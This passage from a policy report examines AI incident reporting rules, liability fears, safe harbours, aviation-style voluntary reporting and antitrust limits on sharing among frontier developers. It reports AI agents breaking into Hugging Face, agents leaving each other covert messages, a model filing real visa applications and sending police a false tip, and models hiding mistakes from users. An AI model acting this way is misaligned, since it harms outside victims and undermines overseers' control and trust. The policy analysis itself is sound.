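According to Mondaq, a provider that ignores a request from the AI Office or answers misleadingly risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. If the answers remain inadequate, the AI Office can test the model itself, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

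### Several reports for one event

Suppose an agent disables part of a hospital's network, a patient dies, and all four laws apply to the developer. The developer must report to the AI Office within two days, because a hospital network is probably critical infrastructure. It must report to New York's financial services department, Illinois' emergency agency and Illinois' Attorney General within 72 hours, and to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If other patients are still in danger, it must also alert a suitable public safety authority within 24 hours.

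Laws not specific to AI can also require reporting. According to CNA's explainer, all 50 states require notice when certain kinds of personal data leak, and a publicly traded company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

The state forms are short and similar enough that a developer could copy most of one report into the other two. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. IRMI lists the same four items for New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a near-identical form for Illinois.

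The difficult part of the report is explaining why the incident qualifies. The company has to decide, within 72 hours in two of the states, whether the event meets a definition that lawyers can dispute for months. A cautious company might report every event that comes close, while one that fears publicity or lawsuits can easily argue for reporting nothing, because three of the four clauses require actual harm.

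Short forms also produce reports with little detail. None of the three states asks for the fields that explain an incident, such as the log or the cause. Reports under the EU's Code are more informative because they include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. A developer that has written a proper report for the EU therefore has most of what it needs for California's, but a report written for California would not meet the EU's requirements.

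According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's office can accept a federal law or federal guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, so that one report could satisfy both governments. The provision has little effect while no federal law requires such reports.

### What regulators may pass on

Other developers cannot learn from a report that stays with the regulator. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), California lets its Attorney General and its Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the list does not include other developers. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists and rival developers cannot obtain them through a records request.

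The public will instead get an annual report, which the Office must publish starting in 2027. It will contain anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents the Office has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. No breakout has clearly met the threshold, so the first report may have no incidents to cover. If one or two do qualify, removing names won't do much to hide which companies were involved, because the industry has so few.

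California also collects a second kind of document and restricts access to it more tightly. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must send the Office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, by default every three months. The Office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. These summaries could alert the state to a dangerous unreleased model before anything goes wrong, but the statute provides no way to warn anyone else the model might harm.

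New York's office will publish annual reports on AI safety from 2028, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. In Illinois, outsiders are more likely to learn from the yearly independent audits than from the incident reports. Skadden explains that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But an audit examines a company's controls and may reveal little about any single failure.

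The EU AI Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets and other sensitive material that providers send to the AI Office. GovAI points out that developers also have no obligation to share the lessons of an incident with the rest of the industry. The AI Office could presumably issue a general warning that named nobody. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, it might have told every developer to check whether agents in its own tests were leaving each other messages.

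This secrecy makes sense, because companies will write more frankly to an office that keeps their reports private. But it means developers still depend on voluntary channels to share information with each other.

### GovAI's proposals

GovAI's brief recommends seven changes to the American and European rules:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
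3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and see that the lessons reach the whole industry.

Several of these proposals address problems that the summer's incidents exposed. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it, OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation into its own conduct, and developers may delete logs after 30 days. The proposal to cover training and evaluation matters most in Europe, because of the exemption for testing. The Californian form already includes a question about internal use, and its definition excludes only tests designed to provoke deception.

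Near misses are the most contested item, and one objection is that there would be too many to report. A machine-written summary of Wei and Heim's paper gives an estimate of 300 near misses for every harmful event, alongside figures from hospitals. The ratio may not apply to AI agents, but if it did, the three incidents that Anthropic found in July would have come with about 900 near misses at one company.

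Another objection is that nobody knows what counts as a near miss. If a permission check stops an agent from deleting a file, the check has worked as intended, and this may happen thousands of times a day. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that no standards exist for AI incidents, and that transparency rules will be unreliable until they do. Incidents are also difficult to count. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise draft EU guidance on a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems because it assumes that each incident involves one system and one occurrence. An attack by some 700 agents on one company over three days could count as one event or hundreds.

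Regulators might also struggle to review the reports they receive. In November, the AI Office was still working through its August replies from a few dozen companies, although Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the EU was expanding the office. Thousands of near-miss reports would be far harder to handle, and if the office filed them unread, the reporting requirement would burden developers without making anybody safer.

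Supporters of near-miss reporting mainly reply that a threshold of death or injury is useless as an early warning. California's legislature wrote in its statute's findings that reporting should inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", yet three of the statute's four clauses apply only after somebody has been hurt or property destroyed. In an opinion piece about Australia, Tsipursky suggests managing the volume of reports by starting with government agencies and high-impact systems, trying out a common template, and widening the scheme as regulators learn. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, a supporter of a US federal incident database proposes a narrower scheme, in which reports of deaths, disrupted infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction would be mandatory and reports of near misses voluntary.

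That narrower scheme would still have missed the Hugging Face breach, unless the company counts as critical infrastructure. The breach was not a near miss either, since the agents did get in. Lawmakers could close much of the gap by also requiring a report when an AI agent enters an outsider's computer system without permission. That trigger is reasonably clear, and the number of reports looks manageable, since Anthropic's July review found such break-ins in only six test runs.

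## Voluntary reporting in the United States and the fear of lawsuits

Few AI incidents have clearly triggered a legal duty to report, so in the United States other developers usually learn of a failure only if somebody volunteers the information. Sean McGregor began building the AI Incident Database in 2018 to make such voluntary reporting normal. He meant it to be one of many linked collections, with companies and governments each gathering incidents and sharing them. He named the organisation behind it the Responsible AI Collaborative to show that the work should not be a solo effort.

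By September 2023 the database held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents, according to Dixon and Frase. They found only one other collection of the same kind, and it sorted its entries into different categories, which made the two hard to combine. In June 2026 McGregor said he thinks fear of lawsuits is the main reason companies never joined in.

### How an honest report becomes evidence

In the invented example, a travel company's agent emailed 212 customers' passport numbers to a stranger. The company's record of the incident could reach a jury as follows.

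1. **Harm.** A customer whose identity somebody has stolen sues for damages. She has to show that she suffered a harm, and the company's own summary goes a long way towards showing it.
2. **Fault.** She must also show that the company was careless. If she sues the supplier of the model under product liability law, she must show that the product was defective, sometimes without having to prove carelessness.
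3. **Discovery.** Her lawyers request every document about how the agent handled outside email, and the company has to hand over the incident record with the rest.
4. **Trial.** The line "an update on 28 February switched off the filter" becomes evidence. The rule against second-hand statements generally doesn't keep it out, because the company's own staff wrote it.

Records of near misses can be an even greater legal risk. Nobody can sue over the near miss itself, but a record of it makes the next lawsuit harder to defend. If an engineer had noted in January that the filter almost let a similar email through, the note would show that the company knew about the danger, which could increase the damages.

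McGregor argues that this risk is growing because courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. He cites a March 2026 jury verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits awaiting the outcome. It is less clear how far this will extend to AI agents. Legal experts cited in The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* warn that product liability and anti-hacking laws were not written with AI models in mind. This uncertainty probably makes company lawyers more cautious.

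Attorney–client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made for the purpose of legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Upjohn* (1981). The travel company can refuse to produce an engineer's email to its lawyer, but the engineer still has to answer if asked under oath when the filter went off.

A related rule protects documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Courts often refuse to apply it to documents the company would have written anyway. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm commissioned a report on the causes from the security company Mandiant. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to give the report to the plaintiffs because the bank would have wanted much the same report without any lawsuit. Reports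 that engineers write to fix a problem are therefore among the hardest to protect.

Most federal appeals courts hold that a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to a government agency also loses the privilege against everyone else. Federal evidence rules stop plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that a product was defective, but most courts don't apply this rule to the investigation that led to the repair.

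This account of a company's incentives is convincing, but fear of lawsuits has clearly not stopped all disclosure. In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing regular reports on unexpected model behaviour, starting with six cases, including models hiding mistakes from users. OpenAI called these an initial set and not a full account, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. Its officials had earlier known about their agents' use of DSeWiki and chosen not to disclose it, on the grounds that it was not a security incident. Companies that report voluntarily also choose what to report, and liability is only one of their considerations.

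### McGregor's advice

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. The travel company's engineers might then receive an instruction to test the email filter after every update, but no account of the leaked passports. McGregor is working with the group Arcadia Impact on how to organise this.

The approach might well prevent a repeat at the same company, but it defeats the original purpose of the database because other companies would learn nothing. It may also offer less legal protection than he hopes, since involving a lawyer does not make a routine engineering process privileged, and the logs remain open to discovery.

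He advises governments to begin with AI security incidents and to label the data as such. Governments already coordinate the exchange of information about software vulnerabilities, and companies mostly accept this. Collecting evidence of harm that could increase powerful companies' liabilities is much harder politically. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which gathers data on dangerous goods, has had to defend its authority to do so.

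Starting with security leaves out many of the harms the database was built to record, such as a chatbot allegedly encouraging a teenager to commit suicide or a camera system mistaking the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate. McGregor hopes governments will broaden the scope once they have the staff and experience. They might equally stop at security, because the political obstacles to collecting reports of other harms would remain.

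### The ten federal practices

The federal government set up a roughly similar voluntary channel on 16 October 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. NIST is the US standards institute, the NSA is an intelligence agency that also works on computer security, and CISA is the civilian cybersecurity agency. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

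The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, which makes the definition far broader than California's. The agencies' term "control near miss" applies the usual meaning of near miss to these incidents.

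"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. The travel company's leak is not a control incident, because the agent was following a stranger's hidden instructions. Hoefer defends the distinction because an agent being tricked is very different from an agent crossing a boundary by itself. In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga calls the distinction a blind spot and asks for more attention to the organisations that agents harm. His company sells security services to such organisations, but he is right that a victim needs help in both cases.

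The last three practices deal with reporting. National Law Review summarises what a developer should send to whom:

- **Affected parties:** notice to everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they were only a stepping stone, with timelines and transcripts for their security staff.
- **Government:** whatever the law already requires, including cyber incident reports to CISA. After that, voluntary reports on control incidents and near misses go to NIST's AI centre, called CAISSI, and to a similar centre at the NSA. These should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why.
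- **The public:** details as early as feasible, where appropriate, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds.

Developers should also give outsiders a way to report incidents to them. This helps victims who know whose agent was responsible, but Hugging Face did not know.

The agencies also want developers to preserve whatever model weights, test environments and tamper-resistant logs an investigation needs, including logs of actions that a safeguard rejected, and to write an after-action report. Public collections lack records of this kind.

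They are also the first thing a plaintiff's lawyer would request. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review point out that the agencies do not mention privilege, and they expect the practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably. A developer may then look careless if it ignores the practices, but following them produces organised records that opponents could use against it in a lawsuit. NIST plans further work on information sharing, but MeriTalk reports that the agency has set no deadlines.

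### The White House task force

A week before the agencies published their voluntary practices, the White House announced that reporting was compulsory. On 4 October, Trump had set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of federal officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. After Anthropic disclosed that its model had filed visa applications, the task force described disclosing and remedying such incidents as a national security obligation. Its statement included no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

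The task force is not a regulator, as Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian article from November, points out, so the obligation seems to rest on political pressure. Clayton cited the visa case on 17 October as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in February 2027. Its vice chair Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, is designing the reporting process in the meantime.

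The White House AI task force changed its tone at a meeting on 12 November, but accounts differ on whom it wants to protect. In Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report relaying Bloomberg, an unnamed official says agencies should limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes the relief as being for companies whose defences were overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* cites an official statement about protecting critical infrastructure providers that come forward.

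The relief seems more likely to be meant for victims, since that matches the statement on the record. In that case, a hospital that an AI agent had attacked would benefit, but the agent's developer might not. Either way, customers could still sue, because agencies can only promise to hold back their own enforcement.

Other parts of the government are preparing to enforce the law more actively. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November to coordinate criminal and civil cases and to serve as the department's main contact with the White House group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the White House group, points to existing product liability law as a way to hold developers accountable. The chairman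 of the Federal Trade Commission, which Shorouk News describes as preparing the ground for legal action against AI companies, is also a member. A developer considering reporting to the White House group would have to consider that enforcement officials might read the report.

In its latest step, on 3 December, the group agreed with six companies on dates for hiring external auditors and setting internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* mentions no reporting duty in the agreement.

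### What protects a voluntary reporter today

The main federal protection for companies that share security information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It covers "cyber threat indicators", meaning information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a method of attack or a weakness in a system. Companies can share these with each other or the government without being sued for the sharing itself. They also do not waive legal privilege by sharing indicators with the government. The Act restricts how regulators may use the indicators and gives companies some relief from competition law.

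The Act may expire soon. Congress let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 and has since extended it for short periods. CNA and Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, both reported that as of mid-November 2026 it was due to expire in December. Companies would keep the Act's protection for information they shared before it expired, but not for later reports.

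The Act's definition of a threat does not require a human hacker, although Congress had human hackers in mind. It covers actions on a computer system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the system's security or its data. So whether the Act applies to a control incident seems to depend on what the agent did.

| Event | Control incident? | Would the 2015 Act cover a report? |
|---|---|---|
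| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes for the attack methods and the stolen credentials; doubtful for why the agents attacked |
| Anthropic's model files visa applications on the real government site | Yes | Doubtful. The form was public and the model broke into nothing |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip | Yes | Hardly. This is no threat to a computer system |
| Travel company's agent obeys a stranger's email | No | Yes for the email, which is a method of attack |
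| Agent tries to delete customer records, and a permission check stops it | Probably a near miss | Arguable |

The last column shows how poorly the Act fits the federal practices. The agencies want reports to explain why an agent acted as it did, but that explanation is the part least likely to count as a cyber threat indicator. Immunity for reports to the government also generally depends on using a system that the Department of Homeland Security runs through CISA, so a voluntary report sent straight to NIST's or the NSA's centre would probably not be covered.

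Even where the Act applies, it protects only the sharing. The travel company's customers cannot sue it for sending the malicious email to CISA, but they can still sue it over their passports. Public records law would probably keep a confidential report to NIST away from journalists, but a plaintiff can still get the company's own copy through discovery.

H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2026, would fill part of the gap. McGregor describes it as an attempt to define terms ranging from vulnerabilities and hazards to accidents and misuse, and to create a path to federal incident reporting that starts as voluntary. It could therefore cover the false police tip, which the 2015 Act almost certainly does not. He mentions no protection against lawsuits, and without it the bill would give companies a place to report and a set of defined terms, but not much more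 reason to report. Delo reported that federal legislation on AI incident reporting had stalled in Congress by November.

### How pilots report to NASA

Supporters of voluntary reporting usually take aviation as their model. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

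The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received about two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

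A pilot who descends below her assigned altitude, for example, can send NASA a form with her name on a detachable strip. Analysts read the report and may call her with questions. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA and others who can fix it. They then remove identifying details, return the strip with a date stamp as proof that she reported, and put the anonymous account in a public database.

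In return, the FAA may not use the report against her and will waive a fine or suspension if it learns of the error some other way, though it can still record the violation. The waiver applies only if she reported within ten days, the error was not deliberate and did not show a lack of competence, and the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes are exceptions, and NASA passes reports about them to the authorities with the names attached.

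An AI scheme could copy much of this procedure, but NASA's independence would be hard to reproduce. CAISI cannot fine anyone, which makes it a better recipient than the task force. However, two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September would create a five-member investigation board without regulatory powers, according to ExecutiveGov. Such a board might be a more neutral recipient.

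Anonymity would be even harder to achieve, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. The FAA's waiver does not protect pilots from passengers' lawsuits. Pilots are fairly safe from such lawsuits because nobody can trace a published report to the pilot who filed it. A developer would lack that protection, so a faithful copy of the aviation scheme would leave McGregor's problem largely unsolved.

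The exceptions would also exclude the most serious cases. If an AI scheme treated a break-in at an outside company like an air accident, it would not have protected OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. It might have protected a report on the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in late May.

Aviation combines voluntary reports with mandatory accident reports from airlines. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. They recommend combining voluntary reporting with mandatory reporting and reports from the public.

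### Safe harbours and the victims

Lawmakers would need a safe harbour that also binds courts to remove the fear of lawsuits, but this could shield negligent companies. A developer that had ignored warnings could report the resulting incident and then claim that its account of those warnings was confidential. Victims often have no way other than a lawsuit to learn what happened inside a company. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced American tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents, many of which showed what the companies had known about smoking.

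Supporters can reply that the law can protect a report without protecting the facts in it. Congress did this for cyber incident reports to CISA in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Plaintiffs cannot obtain the report or any document created solely to prepare it, and they cannot use either in court. Everything else remains open to discovery. Under a similar rule for AI incidents, the travel company could explain the disabled filter to a federal agency in confidence. Its customers could still obtain the activity log and the record of the 28 February update, and question the engineers under oath.

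The line between protected and unprotected records is harder to draw in practice. A 2005 federal law protects reports that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations but not medical records, and hospitals and patients have fought in court over which documents it covers. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not use the law to withhold incident reports that the state already required. Under a similar law, AI developers would have the same incentive as hospitals to put as much as possible into the protected file.

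The reply is also somewhat weaker for AI than for aviation or medicine, because the bare facts can be hard to interpret. Even Wijk and colleagues could not read all the transcripts they received from the Hugging Face incident. A customer with a similar number of logs and no access to the developer's analysis would need expensive experts, and possibly the model itself, which the developer may have shut down.

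A reasonable safe harbour would therefore require the developer to preserve the logs and the model, so that victims can still obtain the facts. The developer would also have to notify the people affected before claiming any protection, because people cannot sue over a breach they don't know about. According to TechRadar, OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened.

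## Sharing between competitors: frontier AI developers and self-driving car companies

A safe harbour would keep an incident report away from plaintiffs, but competitors could still use it to fix their own products for free or to win over the reporting company's customers. Frontier developers nevertheless have a formal channel for warning each other, under an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025.

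### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum has piloted the agreement among its six members, which include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Taking part is voluntary, and the Frontier Model Forum kept the scope narrow on purpose. Members share information in three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws in a model or its safeguards. Examples are jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning (corrupting a model by tampering with its training data).
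- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who the attackers are and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

Suppose Anthropic finds a paragraph of text that makes its model answer dangerous laboratory questions. Anthropic can pass the text to OpenAI, which may use it to test its own model, build a filter or train the model to refuse. The agreement lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, so OpenAI could not use the text in a sales pitch against Anthropic.

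The Forum has said less about how the sharing works. It built legal and technical systems to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, and it brings together the teams that work on fixes. In its description, the Forum doesn't say whether a sender can stay anonymous or how fast a warning arrives.

The Forum calls the first year's results promising and reports "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but this is weak evidence because it gives no examples or counts. Longpre and colleagues found little such sharing. Both accounts could be right, because Longpre and colleagues looked at flaws that outside researchers report, while Forum members may mostly exchange what their own staff find.

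The three categories suit attacks on models better than accidents that models cause. None of them covers what may be the most useful lesson of the Hugging Face breach, that staff saw two alerts and let the tests go on. OpenAI's discovery in late May 2026 that its agents were leaving each other messages would probably have qualified as a capability of concern, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI warned the other five members about it before July.

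### What competition law forbids

Competition authorities are suspicious of conversations between rivals because a conversation can have the same effect as an agreement. If two developers tell each other that they will raise prices in January, both can do so without fear of losing customers to the other, even though neither has promised anything.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing and agreed limits on output as illegal without requiring proof of harm. For most other cooperation, including information exchanges, they apply the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

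Safety is a weaker antitrust defence than it may seem. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low-priced engineering endangers the public. AI developers would hardly need this defence to exchange jailbreaks, because doing so doesn't restrain competition, but they might well need it for an agreement to slow down AI development.

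The EU's equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It covers exchanges that fall short of an agreement, and sharing future prices or quantities with a rival can breach it even without proof that customers paid more. The closest precedent for AI developers is a 2021 case in which the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. At regular technical meetings, they and Daimler had agreed on tank sizes for AdBlue, a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, and so avoided competing to clean it better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of their other cooperation, such as a common design for the tank's filler opening.

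By the same reasoning, AI developers could probably agree on a common format for incident reports, but they would be in legal trouble if they agreed not to build better safeguards than the law requires.

### Which safety data is harmless

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes a similar distinction for US law. Exchanges about threats, model vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques resemble the cybersecurity sharing that the authorities already accept. Exchanges about capabilities, release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation are closer to what the companies compete on. The table applies this distinction to specific messages, but its ratings are rough because a court would look at the circumstances.

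| What one developer tells another | Risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a jailbreak | Low | Helps both fix a flaw and contains no business plans |
| An attacker's methods and internet addresses | Low | US authorities have said such sharing is unlikely to be a problem |
| A redacted incident log | Fairly low | Depends on whether it reveals customers or unreleased products |
| An unreleased model's score on a hacking test | Moderate | Useful for safety, but shows how good the next product is |
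| Next year's computing capacity | High | Shows how much the company will be able to sell |
| Planned release dates or prices | High | The rival can relax, or adjust its own |
| A promise to delay a release if the other does too | Very high | This is an agreement to limit output |

The unreleased model's score belongs in the Forum's third category, but model capabilities are also on Mondaq's list of sensitive subjects. The developers could reduce the risk by sharing only that a model has passed a danger threshold. They could also wait until after release, but the warning would then be less useful.

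### Has any authority given clearance?

No competition authority appears to have cleared the Forum's agreement. The nearest thing to clearance is a 2014 policy statement in which the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The statement covers technical details such as the signature of an attack, and doesn't settle what companies may tell each other about an unreleased model.

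American companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. In October 2014, it gave a favourable answer to CyberPoint, which planned a platform for sharing threat information. Frontier developers could request such a letter too. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's competition work, has said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". In September 2026, the department was considering new guidance on AI safety.

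Companies also lack general guidance. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, an article in the newsletter aicentral, the authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. They began an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and took comments until May, but had not issued one when the article was written. Experts consulted in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an antitrust exemption for AI companies, though many wanted guidance or prompt business review letters.

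Mondaq points out that private plaintiffs could still sue after a favourable letter, because guidance binds only the agency's own enforcement decisions, although courts may find it persuasive. Plaintiffs who win normally receive three times their losses. A US statute on joint research and production reduces this to actual losses for ventures that notify the authorities, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the protection as only partial.

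Much of the public argument in 2026 was about slowing down AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law so that rivals could discuss certain safety matters, including a slower pace. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under the previous administration, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

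Kanter's view seems right for most incident data. Competition law is a poor excuse for a developer to keep quiet about a jailbreak, at least in the United States. Uncertainty is a better explanation for withholding test results on unreleased models.

### A joint standards body and the "cartel" objection

Three of the developers want to go further than exchanging warnings. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei published his essay on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed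 the work on 15 September.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. A common reporting standard could remove an administrative barrier, but the companies have not said how the body would punish a member that ignored the standard.

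Their model is FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Stan reports that the AI companies also wanted federal oversight but decided to proceed without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Proceeding without oversight may weaken their legal position. In 1975, the Supreme Court let the New York Stock Exchange keep its fixed commissions partly because the SEC supervised them, and a private AI body without such supervision could hardly make the same argument.

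Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In his blog post of 13 September, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who writes them and whose interests they protect. If the new body required an outside test that cost $5 million per model, OpenAI would barely notice the expense, but a small developer might have to give up. A company that helps set the threshold can also influence when a competitor's model reaches the market, as aicentral points out.

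Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended coordination, saying that the industry needs enough time to develop AI safely and that people become frightened when any company seems likely to cut corners. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* also quotes him calling for "a great culture of transparent reporting" about accidents. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the three companies needed no waiver to talk about safety.

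Altman gives a decent reason to cooperate but doesn't answer Gomez's question about who gets to take part. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, offered a better answer years earlier. They argued that industry standards raise fewer competition concerns if governments mandate them, if companies develop them in an open process, or if everyone can use them on fair terms. The planned body has no government mandate, so its case depends on letting smaller companies in. (Cohere competes with the three founders, so Gomez has a commercial interest in the outcome, as they do.)

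The objection also applies, though less strongly, to the exchange of warnings. Cohere is not among the six companies in the Forum's pilot, so it may learn of a jailbreak later than they do. The Forum plans to admit other frontier developers. This would make a leak more likely, but a small developer with an unprotected model also endangers the public.

### A dedicated sharing organisation

Neither the Forum nor the planned standards body is designed for the hospitals, hosting companies and government agencies that AI agents might attack. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* called for dedicated, trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons among AI developers, other industries and government. More than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society helped rank the agenda's proposals, and this one came second for importance and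 sixth for cost-effectiveness.

Other industries have organisations of this kind, called information sharing and analysis centres. American banks set one up in 1999. A bank that notices a new kind of attack can send the details to the centre, whose staff warn the other members without naming the bank. In the Hugging Face case, such a centre could have received the attacked company's list of stolen credentials on 16 July and asked developers whether their agents held any of them. If OpenAI had checked, this might have saved part of the four days it took to connect the two investigations.

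The agenda also recommends that government share classified intelligence about hostile states with AI companies. This would give developers a reason to join that they would lack if they only had to report information.

The ranking shows what a small group of mostly security-minded people consider urgent, but it is weak evidence of whether companies would join. Several of the agenda's lead contributors work for Irregular, the contractor whose tests led to some of the summer's incidents. They disclosed that the agenda could expand the market for Irregular's services, but that conflict mainly concerns the agenda's proposals on testing and auditing. A central organisation could give companies a place to send warnings, but it would still depend on companies sending them.

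### What self-driving car companies keep to themselves

Self-driving car companies face a similar decision about their crash data, which includes near-crashes as well as crashes. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports accounts from twelve employees who work with such data every day. They described how their companies manage and share it, what gets in the way, and what they would ideally want.

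The interviews revealed two main barriers:

1. Crash data contains knowledge about how a company builds its cars. A useful dataset is expensive to assemble, and its contents can reveal the machine learning models and infrastructure behind it. Sharing is "political and fraught" even between teams in the same company.
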